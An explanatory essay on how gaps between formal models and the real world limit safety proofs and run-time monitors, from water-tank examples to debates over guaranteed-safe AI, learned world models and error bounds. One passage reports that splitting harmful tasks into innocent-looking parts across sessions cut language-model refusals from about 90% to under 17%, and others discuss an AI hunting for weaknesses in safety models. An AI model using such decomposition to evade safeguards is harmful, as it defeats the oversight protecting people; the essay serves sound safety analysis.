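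Measuring an error rate takes a collection of examples with known answers. *HiddenLens* (2026) provides one, with 312 software requirements in which annotators marked 847 hidden assumptions. It also introduces a system of language models that finds and classifies such assumptions, asks questions about them and helps to resolve them. But a score on this collection measures agreement with the annotators. A real assumption that they overlooked counts as a false alarm if a language model finds it, and doesn't count at all if the model overlooks it too. The requirements are also ordinary prose about matters such as performance and user behaviour, so a tool that does well on them might still miss what a transition relation leaves out.

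A more direct test would be to delete one variable or cause from a model that engineers trust and ask what is missing. For example, testers could remove the variable that tracks whether the drain is jammed from the version of the tank model that includes it. They would know the right answer, so they could count both misses and false alarms. However, this test would only measure success on omissions that somebody had already thought of.

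Language models now also write formalizations, and a model that reviews its own work may again fail to mention assumptions it treats as obvious. The pendulum experiment is a small example, in which ChatGPT supplied the equations and then gave an incomplete account of them. An author and a reviewer with the same habits are more likely to make matching errors that let a bug pass verification.

In the pendulum experiment, ChatGPT recovered both assumptions once somebody else chose the questions, so a fixed list of questions like the one in the table should help even when the author and reviewer are the same model. For questions that aren't on any list, it seems wiser to use a different model, or a person who has worked with real tanks. We can't tell from one experiment how much either would help.

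### Comparing the model with samples

Even after engineers list their assumptions, they often cannot prove that the model covers everything the system's surroundings can do, as Hsieh (2023) explains in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can check how a car's vision system responds to all of them.

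Hsieh treats the camera and the neural network behind it as a single unit that reports the car's position in its lane. The true position is known in a simulator, so the unit's errors are easy to measure. Hsieh works out a range of errors for which the car provably stays safe, then runs simulations to get an estimated probability, rather than a proof, that the real errors fall inside that range.

The estimate applies to conditions like those in the simulations. A simulator is also a model, as Smith pointed out, so it may leave out the same things as the proof. This is a good reason to keep checking once the system is operating in the real world.

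### How does a run-time monitor work?

A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the model allows the observed behaviour. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a verified model and prove that it checks this correctly.

The monitor compares each reading with the one before. For the tank, let x be the last level and x′ the new one. The question is whether any inflow that the model permits could have taken the water from x to x′. The engineer can answer it in advance for every pair of readings:

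1. If x ≤ 7, the model says x′ = x + i, where i is 0 or 1. A suitable inflow exists exactly when the level has stayed the same or risen by 1.
2. If x ≥ 8, the model says x′ = x + i − 2. A suitable inflow exists exactly when the level has fallen by 1 or 2.
3. The inflow i no longer appears in either condition, so the monitor needs only the two readings and a subtraction.

Mitsch and Platzer have a theorem prover do this for models with continuous motion. Their example is also a water tank, in which a controller chooses a net flow f at least once every ε seconds. The flow may not exceed (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level and m is the highest safe level, so the tank can't overfill before the next decision. The resulting monitor checks that the flow obeyed this limit, that the new level equals the old level plus f times the elapsed time, that no more than ε seconds have passed, and that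 neither level is negative. A programmer writing such a check by hand could easily get it wrong. For instance, the model sets a clock to 0 at the start of each cycle, so the programmer might check that the clock reads 0, even though it has been running since then.

Now suppose the drain jams when the level is 8. The supply adds nothing in the first step and 1 unit in each step after that.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
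|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The monitor raises an alarm at step 1, because the model doesn't allow a move from 8 to 8. If the alarm shuts off the supply, the level stays at 8.

Two simpler monitors would raise the alarm later. One that checks the proof's invariant, that the level never exceeds 8, raises it at step 2. One that checks for overflow raises it only at step 4, when water has already spilled. Mitsch and Platzer warn against both. Once the invariant fails, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep the system safe.

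The monitor caught the jam without a variable for the drain's condition, and it can also catch causes that nobody listed. In the tank with the return pipe, the level jumps from 7 to 10 at step 2, which the model doesn't allow, so the alarm comes three steps before the overflow. The tank then holds 10 units and the pipe is empty, so stopping the supply at that point prevents the overflow.

Real gauges aren't exact, so a monitor has to allow for error. If each reading can be wrong by up to e, the change between two readings can be wrong by up to 2e. The level should fall by at least 1 with the drain open, and it won't fall at all with the drain jammed. The monitor can reliably tell these apart only if 4e is less than 1, so the gauge must be accurate to within a quarter of a unit. With a worse gauge, the engineer has to accept either false alarms or missed jams.

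### Monitoring particular assumptions

An alarm from this kind of monitor doesn't show what went wrong. A rise of 3 units could come from a return pipe or a bucket. If engineers have already written an assumption down, they can monitor it separately and get a more useful message.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, do this for a car's cruise control. The program's inputs are whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that once the car has judged conditions safe, at every later moment it will either be braking or eventually judge them safe again.

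The first check allowed any combination of the four inputs at any time. The model checker examined 949 states in about 20 minutes. The second check assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once. These assumptions reduced the check to 355 states and less than five minutes.

The original program ignored a driver who tried to accelerate in unsafe conditions. Many people think that a car shouldn't overrule its driver, so the researchers wrote a version that obeys. This version fails the first check, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from braking, but it passes the second, because the model contains no such driver. When they ran it in a simple motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions caused a crash. The monitor recorded an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration and identified the broken assumption.

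The researchers generate the model and the monitor from the same formal expression, so an engineer can't tighten an assumption in the proof and forget to monitor it. They suggest that engineers respond to an alarm during testing by revising the assumption and repeating the proof, and that an alarm after release could trigger a switch to a human driver or a backup system.

This depends on having already stated the assumption. In *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (2024), Aniculăesei similarly argues that monitors checking only a system's requirements can't detect that an assumption about its surroundings has failed if nobody defined that assumption during design.

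Some stated assumptions also cannot be observed directly, so a monitor can only estimate how likely they are to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines several such estimates into one. If a proof needs two assumptions with estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest method multiplies these to get 0.72.

They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, each with a neural network controller and two monitors. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system stayed safe. For the car, the two monitors alone had errors of 0.285 and 0.241, while the product had an error of 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the product's error was 0.107, barely better than the best single monitor's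 0.111.

Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. In the worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the car's chance of staying safe by 18 percentage points. That is a large error for a safety system, though each monitor alone overstated the chance by about 45 points.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, but the same frost could jam the drain and freeze the gauge. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together, the probability that both hold is 90%, but multiplying gives 81%. In this case the error is on the safe side, because the product understates the probability. More fundamentally, the theory gives the real system and the model the same state variables, so a confidence of 0.95 rests on the assumption that no important variable is missing.

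### What can a monitor miss?

A monitor can only check sensor readings against the model. If the tank's gauge sticks at 5, the monitor never raises an alarm, even while the tank overflows, because the model allows the level to stay at 5 forever. The monitor also misses the pressure surge that spilled a unit between two readings. If someone empties a 1-unit bucket into the tank while the supply is off, the level rises by 1, just as it would with the supply on, so the monitor cannot detect the difference. A flow meter on the supply would reveal the bucket, and a second gauge could reveal the stuck one, but someone would first have to think them worth installing.

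Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge the problem of events between sensor readings. Their method can rule out harm in those intervals if engineers know a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Otherwise, it detects departures only when the sensors take a reading.

A variable missing from the model also stays hidden until it has some effect. The tank could run below 8 for a year without an alarm and then overflow the first time the drain was needed, so an operator might occasionally fill it to 8 as a test. A monitor that watches a single run also can't check secrecy, because secrecy is a claim about how two runs compare.

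The alarm may also come too late. If the supply is on when the drain jams at 8, the first bad reading is 9. The tank can hold one more unit, so the operator has one step to stop the supply. With the key-storage device, there would be no time to respond.

Whether a monitor can act in time depends on where the problem appears. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a ModelPlex monitor that sits between the controller and the devices it operates, where it can veto an unsafe command and substitute a safe one. The system can recover because the unsafe command has not yet had any physical effect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) contrasts this with departures from the model that appear in the physical world. Even the earliest possible detection of such a departure comes too late, because the backup would have had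 to step in when the departure began.

ModelPlex therefore includes a third check, which tests whether any disturbance up to some limit could make the next state unsafe. Suppose the unexplained inflow u is never more than 2, which covers a jammed drain. From a level of 10, the tank could reach 10 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 11 in the next step, so the monitor shuts off the supply in advance and the level can't pass 10. From any lower level, one step isn't enough to cause an overflow, so the monitor doesn't need to act yet. The check works without any sign of a jam, but someone has to know that 2 is a safe limit for u.

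The backup action needs the same scrutiny. Mitsch and Platzer take it from the verified model, where they have proved it safe. In the tank model, the only action that lowers the water is opening the drain, which does nothing if the drain has failed. Shutting off the supply would work, but it needs a second valve, which the original model doesn't contain and which could also jam.

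## Does the gap between model and world defeat safety guarantees for AI?

The water tank has few parts, and an engineer can watch all of them. An advanced AI system might write software, order chemicals and exchange messages with millions of people, and a guarantee about such a system would need a model of whatever those actions could affect. Critics think nobody can build such a model, while defenders think a guarantee needs a less accurate model than critics demand. Each side is right about some tasks. A guarantee can be worth having when harm depends on a few quantities that people can measure and limit, but nobody has shown how to get one for a system that takes open-ended actions in society.

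### Missing rules and missing measurements

In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, compared the guarantees researchers hope for with those engineers get today. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain faults in the code, but it didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

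Dickson doubts that AI guarantees can go further, partly because biology and society have no complete set of rules to reason from. One proposed guarantee is a proof that a DNA synthesis machine's products are harmless. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

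A simulation also needs a starting state, and Dickson thinks we can't measure one well enough. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Society is no easier to measure, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and the builder of a chatbot can't know who will read an answer, and so whose mind to model.

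Some defenders reply that Dickson is attacking a stronger claim than theirs. One proposal is for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires only comparing each order with a list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe keeping the risk of harmful applications below a set limit, which seems to require a model of what the DNA could do to people.

The claim about the list is much easier to prove but covers much less, since it excludes a new pathogen only if the list happens to include that pathogen. If the machine checks each order separately, its model also has no variable for what the customer has bought elsewhere.

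### Do known physical laws close the gap?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants AI-proof infrastructure, denies that the rules are missing. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. The two theories together apply at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

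Omohundro adds that proving something about a system doesn't require simulating it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. Let m be the weight's mass, k the spring's stiffness, x the distance from the resting position, v the velocity and a the acceleration. The law of motion is

ma = −kx

and the total energy is

E = mv²/2 + kx²/2

The energy changes at the rate mva + kxv, which equals v(ma + kx). This is zero by the law of motion, so E stays constant. Since kx²/2 can't exceed E, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting position.

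But this proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight. If someone applies a force F, the law becomes ma = −kx + F, and the energy changes at the rate Fv. A small push in the direction of motion on every swing will eventually take the weight past any limit. The same physics applies in both cases, so the modeller can't use it to decide whether to expect a push.

The full theory of particles likewise applies to drains, frost and people with buckets, but it doesn't determine which of these belong in a model of the tank. A model that tracked every particle would presumably leave nothing out, but nobody could measure its starting state or calculate with it. Engineers therefore use a few larger-scale variables, and they again have to choose which ones.

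Rowhammer, one of Omohundro's own examples, shows this. In this attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until bits in nearby cells flip, which can reveal cryptographic keys. Known physics can explain the effect, but a purely digital model of memory has no variable for it. Omohundro proposes a formal model of the electrical effect, and software that rewrites programs so they never produce the pattern of reads that causes it. That could work for Rowhammer because the attack is already known.

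Omohundro accepts that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary, and that a powerful AI would look for weaknesses in the model. For example, an attacker might tamper with the manufacture of steel beams whose strength an engineer takes for granted. Models should therefore cover ways their own assumptions could fail, and engineers should be able to update their systems as they learn more. This is sensible, but it means that knowing the laws is not enough to guarantee safety.

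### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library called Hypothesis, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a proof holds relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. In Hatfield-Dodds's view this hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". The time would be better spent on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. (Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several, and objects mainly to overclaiming.)

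Moving the problem can still be useful. Threat modelling might identify a jammed drain and a stray bucket as dangers to the tank, but unlike the proof with the catch-all variable u, it wouldn't show how much unexplained water the tank can take.

A threat model, like a world model, can also leave out something that matters. The Air Force's requirement for the Thule radars was in effect a short threat model, and it listed meteors but not the moon. The advantages of threat modelling are that it takes less work and that nobody is likely to mistake a list of dangers for a proof.

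Proofs are becoming easier to produce, though. Omohundro reported a forecast that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and AI agents have since written millions of lines of proof about Signal's code. This weakens Hatfield-Dodds's argument about time in cases where a good model already exists. But those proofs didn't need a model of a human body or a society. Dickson had expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling, and the critics' doubts are about modelling.

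### Can a cautious model be enough?

Defenders of the framework also point out that a guarantee can hold even if the model isn't fully accurate. The model can allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. Operators can monitor the surroundings for signs that the model is wrong, and switch the AI to a safe mode if they find any. The defenders cite aircraft controllers as systems that already have such guarantees.

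A cautious model may be too loose to prove anything. Omohundro gives the example of calculating x − x when x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two x's as separate quantities returns a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the original range into ten equal pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1, but requires ten calculations. Better provers can often reduce this kind of looseness.

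A harder problem is that a model can be cautious only about what it includes, so the tank model with a free drain covered jams but not buckets. Adding u covers both, but only if someone can put a limit on u. An engineer could work out a limit for the tank from the size of the pipes and of any bucket people are likely to use. Nobody knows a similar limit for an AI system that sends emails, since a message might have no effect or might persuade someone to shut down a power station. A model that allowed every possible human response couldn't rule out any harm that people can cause.

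The difficulty arises even when everything involved is software. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet would require the code of every system it might contact, or a proof that it contacts none.

Monitoring has the limits described in the previous section. A safe mode also can't undo what has happened, so it helps much more with a slowly rising water level than with an email that someone has already read.

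### What do the impossibility proofs rule out?

Other researchers argue that guarantees for general AI systems are mathematically impossible. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and must decide which may run. Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately: a program must never open a certain safe, never let its published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. The rule about the safe is the simplest. One program checks each even number above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program follows the rule only if no such number exists, and whether one exists was an unsolved problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

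The general argument uses the same trick:

1. Take any computation, and write a program that first runs it and then opens the safe.
2. This program is harmless exactly when the computation never finishes.
3. A gatekeeper who could eventually confirm every harmless program could therefore confirm every computation that never finishes.
4. No procedure can do that, as follows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem.

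The gatekeeper can run each program and watch it, and so catch every one that opens the safe, but no checkable set of rules approves all the harmless programs and no others. For the rules about secrets and answers, no procedure can confirm every violation either.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that can run programs. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a computer can in principle always determine whether the agent is safe, but the hardest cases may take impractically long.

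Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI systems that rewrite themselves, with a fixed rule turning each program into its successor. The paper defines a safety property as a set of permitted input-output behaviours. Under certain conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

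That conclusion goes further than the theorem. A particular program may be easy to prove safe even if no algorithm can handle every program. Suppose the tank's controller rewrites its planning code every night, but a fixed last line cuts any request for more than 1 unit of water down to 1. Its behaviour can keep changing, but one short proof covers every version as long as the rewriting can't change the last line. Gumbau Mezquita allows for restrictions like this but counts them as a loss of generality.

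Omohundro answers the halting problem in the same way. Engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design programs they know how to verify and refuse the rest. A gatekeeper with this policy would reject the program about even numbers even if it were harmless, but little would be lost. Pérez-Acle agrees that gatekeeping isn't hopeless and describes the theorems as worst-case results. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was not typical and came from programs designed to cause trouble. A time limit also makes every rule checkable, although checking some programs takes about as long as running them to the limit.

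Another result by Gumbau Mezquita concerns verifiers with a "restricted observational vocabulary". Formally, this means that the verifier is given only a program's behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, so a rewrite can make the program misbehave on some other input without changing the verdict. The definition does not describe a model with a missing state variable, though the term sounds as if it does.

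This limits testing. Gumbau Mezquita extends the limit to every verifier that finishes, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program's code. The original tank proof covered any number of steps by examining two cases, so Gumbau Mezquita's result doesn't apply to proofs like it.

These theorems take the program and the rule as exactly given, so they are not about the gap between model and world and would hold even if our models were perfect. The original tank model, by contrast, has only eleven states, so a computer can answer any question about it almost instantly, but it leaves out the jammed drain. Franco and Gershenson do mention the modelling problem when they discuss guaranteed safe AI, which they think can work only if its designers can specify the danger.

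They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In an experiment they cite, language models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks when given the whole task. When the researchers split the tasks into innocent-looking parts and used a separate session for each, the models refused only 6% to 17%. A guarantee about a single session would not cover this, just as a check on a single DNA order does not cover the customer's other orders.

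### Can anyone specify harm?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young (2025) claims that no safety specification can fully capture a concept like harm, and that checking an AI's interpretation of its rules is computationally intractable.

The first claim uses information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether a situation is harmful, and let I be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

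I(O; I) < H(O)

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives a made-up example in which people's judgements about 1,000 medical emergencies have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4 bits, so half of the uncertainty remains.

Standard information theory shows only that I(O; I) can't be larger than H(O). Young rules out equality by arguing that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. But harm can be external without containing any extra information. Suppose that "harm" just means that the tank overflows, which happens in half of all cases, so H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that counts any level above 10 as harmful settles every case, so I(O; I) is also 1 bit, even though the water is outside the specification. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is what the theorem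 was supposed to show.

The assumption is plausible for harm in general. Doctors may disagree about whether to treat one badly injured patient or five with moderate injuries, and no measurement will settle the disagreement. Young contrasts this with structural engineering, where the gap between specification and reality is small and measurable. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a proof that an AI "does no harm", but not to doubt a proof that a tank won't overflow.

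The second claim comes from Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*. Young considers a set of rules in which each ambiguous term has two possible meanings and some combinations of meanings are forbidden. Young proves that deciding whether any combination is allowed is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. No such method is known.

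Young's example has three terms:

- "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

Doing what users ask is incompatible with not recording conversations, and correcting mistakes requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations of meanings are therefore allowed. With 20 terms there would be about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, so the result is not an obstacle when there are few terms. It also concerns consistency rather than correct understanding, since all five combinations pass the test but the people who wrote the rules may have meant only one.

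Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold regardless of what its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips whenever the current is too high. These limits suit robots, but a limit on force doesn't restrict what a chatbot can persuade someone to do.

### Bounded tasks and open-ended ones

The disagreement is easier to judge one claim at a time:

| Claim | What the model must include | What limits the causes left out |
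|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | Water level, inflow and drain | The size of pipes and buckets |
| A robot arm never exceeds a set force | The motor and the arm's movement | The motor's maximum power |
| A DNA machine never makes a listed sequence | The order and the list | Hardware that resists tampering |
| A DNA machine never makes anything harmful | The human body and the buyer's plans | Nothing known |
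| A chatbot never misleads anyone | Its readers and what they believe | Nothing known |

The critics are largely right about the last two claims and the defenders about the first three. Even for those three, someone has to confirm that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that this may require taking the machine apart, and that a person using an AI system over the internet can't check.

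A bounded task also doesn't ensure a good model. The Wi-Fi handshake, the key-storage device and binary search were all bounded tasks, and experts presumably believed they had included everything relevant. It would be safer to call the variables "known" only after people have tried hard to find others, and preferably after attackers have tried too. A bounded task does offer a realistic chance of repair. Once researchers knew about the attack on WPA2, they could add the packet counter and prove the protocol secure again.

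But many of the most valuable uses of AI are open-ended. Omohundro would have an AI write a simple program with a proof of safety for each dangerous task, and forbid it to act if it can't produce both. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software but doubts that it can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some tasks would still go to systems without proofs. Keeping AI as a tool may not last either, because anyone can put the tool in a loop that queries it for the best next action and carries it out.

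Another part of Omohundro's plan is to protect the things a dangerous AI would attack, such as cryptography and computer hardware. This replaces part of an open-ended problem with bounded ones. For example, a proof that a chip shuts down after a set time doesn't require a model of the AI's goals. But the shutdown doesn't prevent harm the AI does before then by permitted means, such as giving bad advice. Omohundro also wants to secure social mechanisms against manipulation, and proving them secure would require the same model of human beliefs as a proof about the chatbot.

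## How could the choices in an AI world model be made inspectable?

Even for a bounded task, someone has to check the world model, and some kinds of world model are much easier to check than others. The table compares three.

| Kind of world model | What a reviewer can read | What is hard to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Named variables, rules and often the writers' reasons | What the writers didn't think of |
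| A program written by a language model | Named variables and rules | Why it has these variables and not others |
| Learned by a neural network | Lists of numbers without names | What the numbers stand for, if anything |

The Wi-Fi model with packet counters is of the first kind. A sceptic could dispute its assumption about message queues because the researchers wrote it down.

For the second kind, developers describe a process to a language model, which writes an ordinary program that simulates the process. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program independently of the language model that wrote it.

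The third kind comes from data. A neural network called an encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. A second network predicts the next list from the current one and the chosen action. The robot models in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) use lists of 192 numbers. Some designs never turn their predictions back into images, so a reviewer can't look at a picture of the predicted state, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out.

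### Do generated programs describe the right situation?

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions into formal world models. Each world model lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions and the probability of each next state. For nine simple games, the researchers also wrote a reference model by hand.

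The language models produced 135 models of these games, and 134 passed a strict check for internal errors, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1. But only 28 matched the reference exactly over the first three moves, even after the researchers allowed for different names. Most of the others had added something. One bidding game had two possible bids, and the task explicitly excluded invented ones, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bids and 101 states. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models more often left out things the researchers expected.

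A mismatch can be harmless, because a model that splits one state into two may behave the same way as the original. But a planner that uses the bidding model will consider strategies that the real game doesn't allow. All 135 game models, including this one, passed a separate automatic checklist of elements a model should include and unsupported assumptions it should avoid. The researchers had switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games.

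For processes with recorded data, the usual test is whether the program reproduces the records. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated program that passed this test perfectly and was still wrong. It simulated loan applications, and in the records every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. The program ignored the recorded times and always used one day. When someone asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, its answer was a day late.

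This program had turned a variable into a constant, and checking it against the records could not have revealed the mistake. The researchers' tool, Vouch, looks for such mistakes by changing inputs. Before it accepts an answer about one applicant's form, it adds time to another applicant's form and checks that the later results change and the earlier ones don't.

Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, or 4.4% of the total. Rejecting programs that didn't reproduce the relevant history exactly left 207 wrong answers, and the targeted tests reduced that to 5. Vouch still accepted answers to 80.1% of the questions. Nearly all the improvement came on one of the three systems used to generate the programs, where Vouch caught 202 wrong answers but also rejected 123 of the 2,052 correct ones.

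Vouch takes its tests from the written rules and the records, so it can't test an influence that appears in neither. It also depends on the old rules still applying. When the researchers added one worker to a team, every program failed the history check and Vouch accepted no answers.

Two other papers found similar limits. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, report that a single generated program often predicts the next step correctly despite using the wrong physical law. They therefore generate a family of programs and choose the one that best predicts longer stretches of unseen data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that accuracy on randomly played games doesn't show that a program is good enough for planning, because random play may rarely involve a rule that matters to a good player.

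### What can people read out of a learned model?

A reviewer can test whether a latent state of 192 unlabelled numbers contains the water level. The test uses a *probe*, a simple formula or small network that estimates a known quantity from the latent state. The reviewer fits the probe on some of the data and measures how accurate it is on the rest.

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, probed models of a simulated robot arm. In a model trained only to predict its own next latent state, the probes could barely recover the gripper's orientation. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers also trained the encoder to make the robot's joint angles, gripper position and orientation recoverable, the correlation rose to 0.98. Developers can therefore make a particular quantity readable from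 a learned model, as long as they know which quantity they want and have measurements of it.

Giving the model the right sensor may not be enough to make it learn a physical property such as stiffness. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look the same but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They scored each probe from 1 for perfect down to about 0 for no better than guessing the average. For stiffness, the score was −0.01 for a model that received touch readings but didn't have to predict them, 0.43 for one that had to predict touch without receiving it, and 0.50 for one that did both. A network trained specifically to estimate stiffness from the same data scored 0.78, so the data did contain the information.

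The same experiments also show two ways for a reviewer to misread a probe:

- A probe can miss something the model uses. Simple probes recovered drag poorly, but the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide became shorter with higher drag at almost exactly the right rate.
- A probe can find something the model uses wrongly. In another model, a probe read drag almost perfectly, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

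A better test is to change the drag in the simulator and see how the forecast changes, but this works only if someone has already included drag.

Probes can also mislead reviewers by relying on correlations in the data. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* reports that probes can recover the speed of a robot's joints from a single scan, although a single scan can't show speed. The probes can do this because certain arm positions tend to go with certain speeds in the data. Similarly, if a tank was usually fuller in winter, a probe might estimate the temperature from the water level in a photograph. A reviewer could then wrongly conclude that the model would notice a frost when the tank was half empty.

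### How far can small errors spread?

A model can be accurate without being readable, so researchers also measure its errors directly. They can encode the state that follows a real step and compare it with the state the model predicts from the encoded starting state. The *abstraction error* bounds how far the two results differ, much like the mismatch in causal abstraction. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that any proof about a learned model is only as reliable as this comparison.

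A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, uses the error in single steps to bound the error in long-term predictions. It assumes that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a plan is its expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, rewards over roughly the next 100 steps make up most of the total.

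Let ε_R be the largest error in predicting a reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in predicting the next state, found by adding up the differences between the real and predicted probabilities. For example, if a tank has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the model gives it no chance of failing, ε_T is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If V is the real value and V̂ the predicted one, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

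Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is often much too high. It treats the model as misplacing another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track how much the real and predicted probabilities still overlap, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. This gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

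The table uses ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Standard limit on the error | Improved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 |

An error of 1% per step is therefore tolerable over ten steps but ruinous over a thousand. A better proof can't tighten the limit in the last column, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. The failing tank is almost the same case. Suppose it earns 1 per step until it fails and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, but the real value is 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that improvements have to come from how people train the model.

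The simulation lemma gives the model and the real process the same set of states, so it doesn't apply directly to latent states. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, extended it to learned models with an encoder. Let L_R be the reward error, L_P the average distance between the encoded real next state and the predicted one, and K the most that the predicted value can change per unit of distance between latent states. Their limit is

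(L_R + γKL_P) / (1 − γ)

This holds everywhere if L_R and L_P are the worst errors over all states and actions. But developers rarely have data from every state, so Gelada and colleagues also prove a version for average errors over the states the system visits. That version limits only the average error in the predicted value.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, show what the switch to averages costs. They learn models with finitely many latent states, which a model checker can then examine. If the encoder gives two real states the same latent state, the difference in how they behave is at most

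(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ) × (1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of time the system spends in each. Suppose that both errors are 0.001 and γ is 0.9. If the system spends a tenth of its time in each state, the limit is 0.019 × 20 = 0.38. If it spends only one step in 10,000 in the second state, the limit rises to about 190, which is useless. The rare state might be the one in which the tank is nearly full.

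The result also assumes that the system keeps returning to the same states in the long run. A simulation can satisfy this by restarting after every failure, but nobody can restart a real plant after an explosion.

### What does the measured error leave out?

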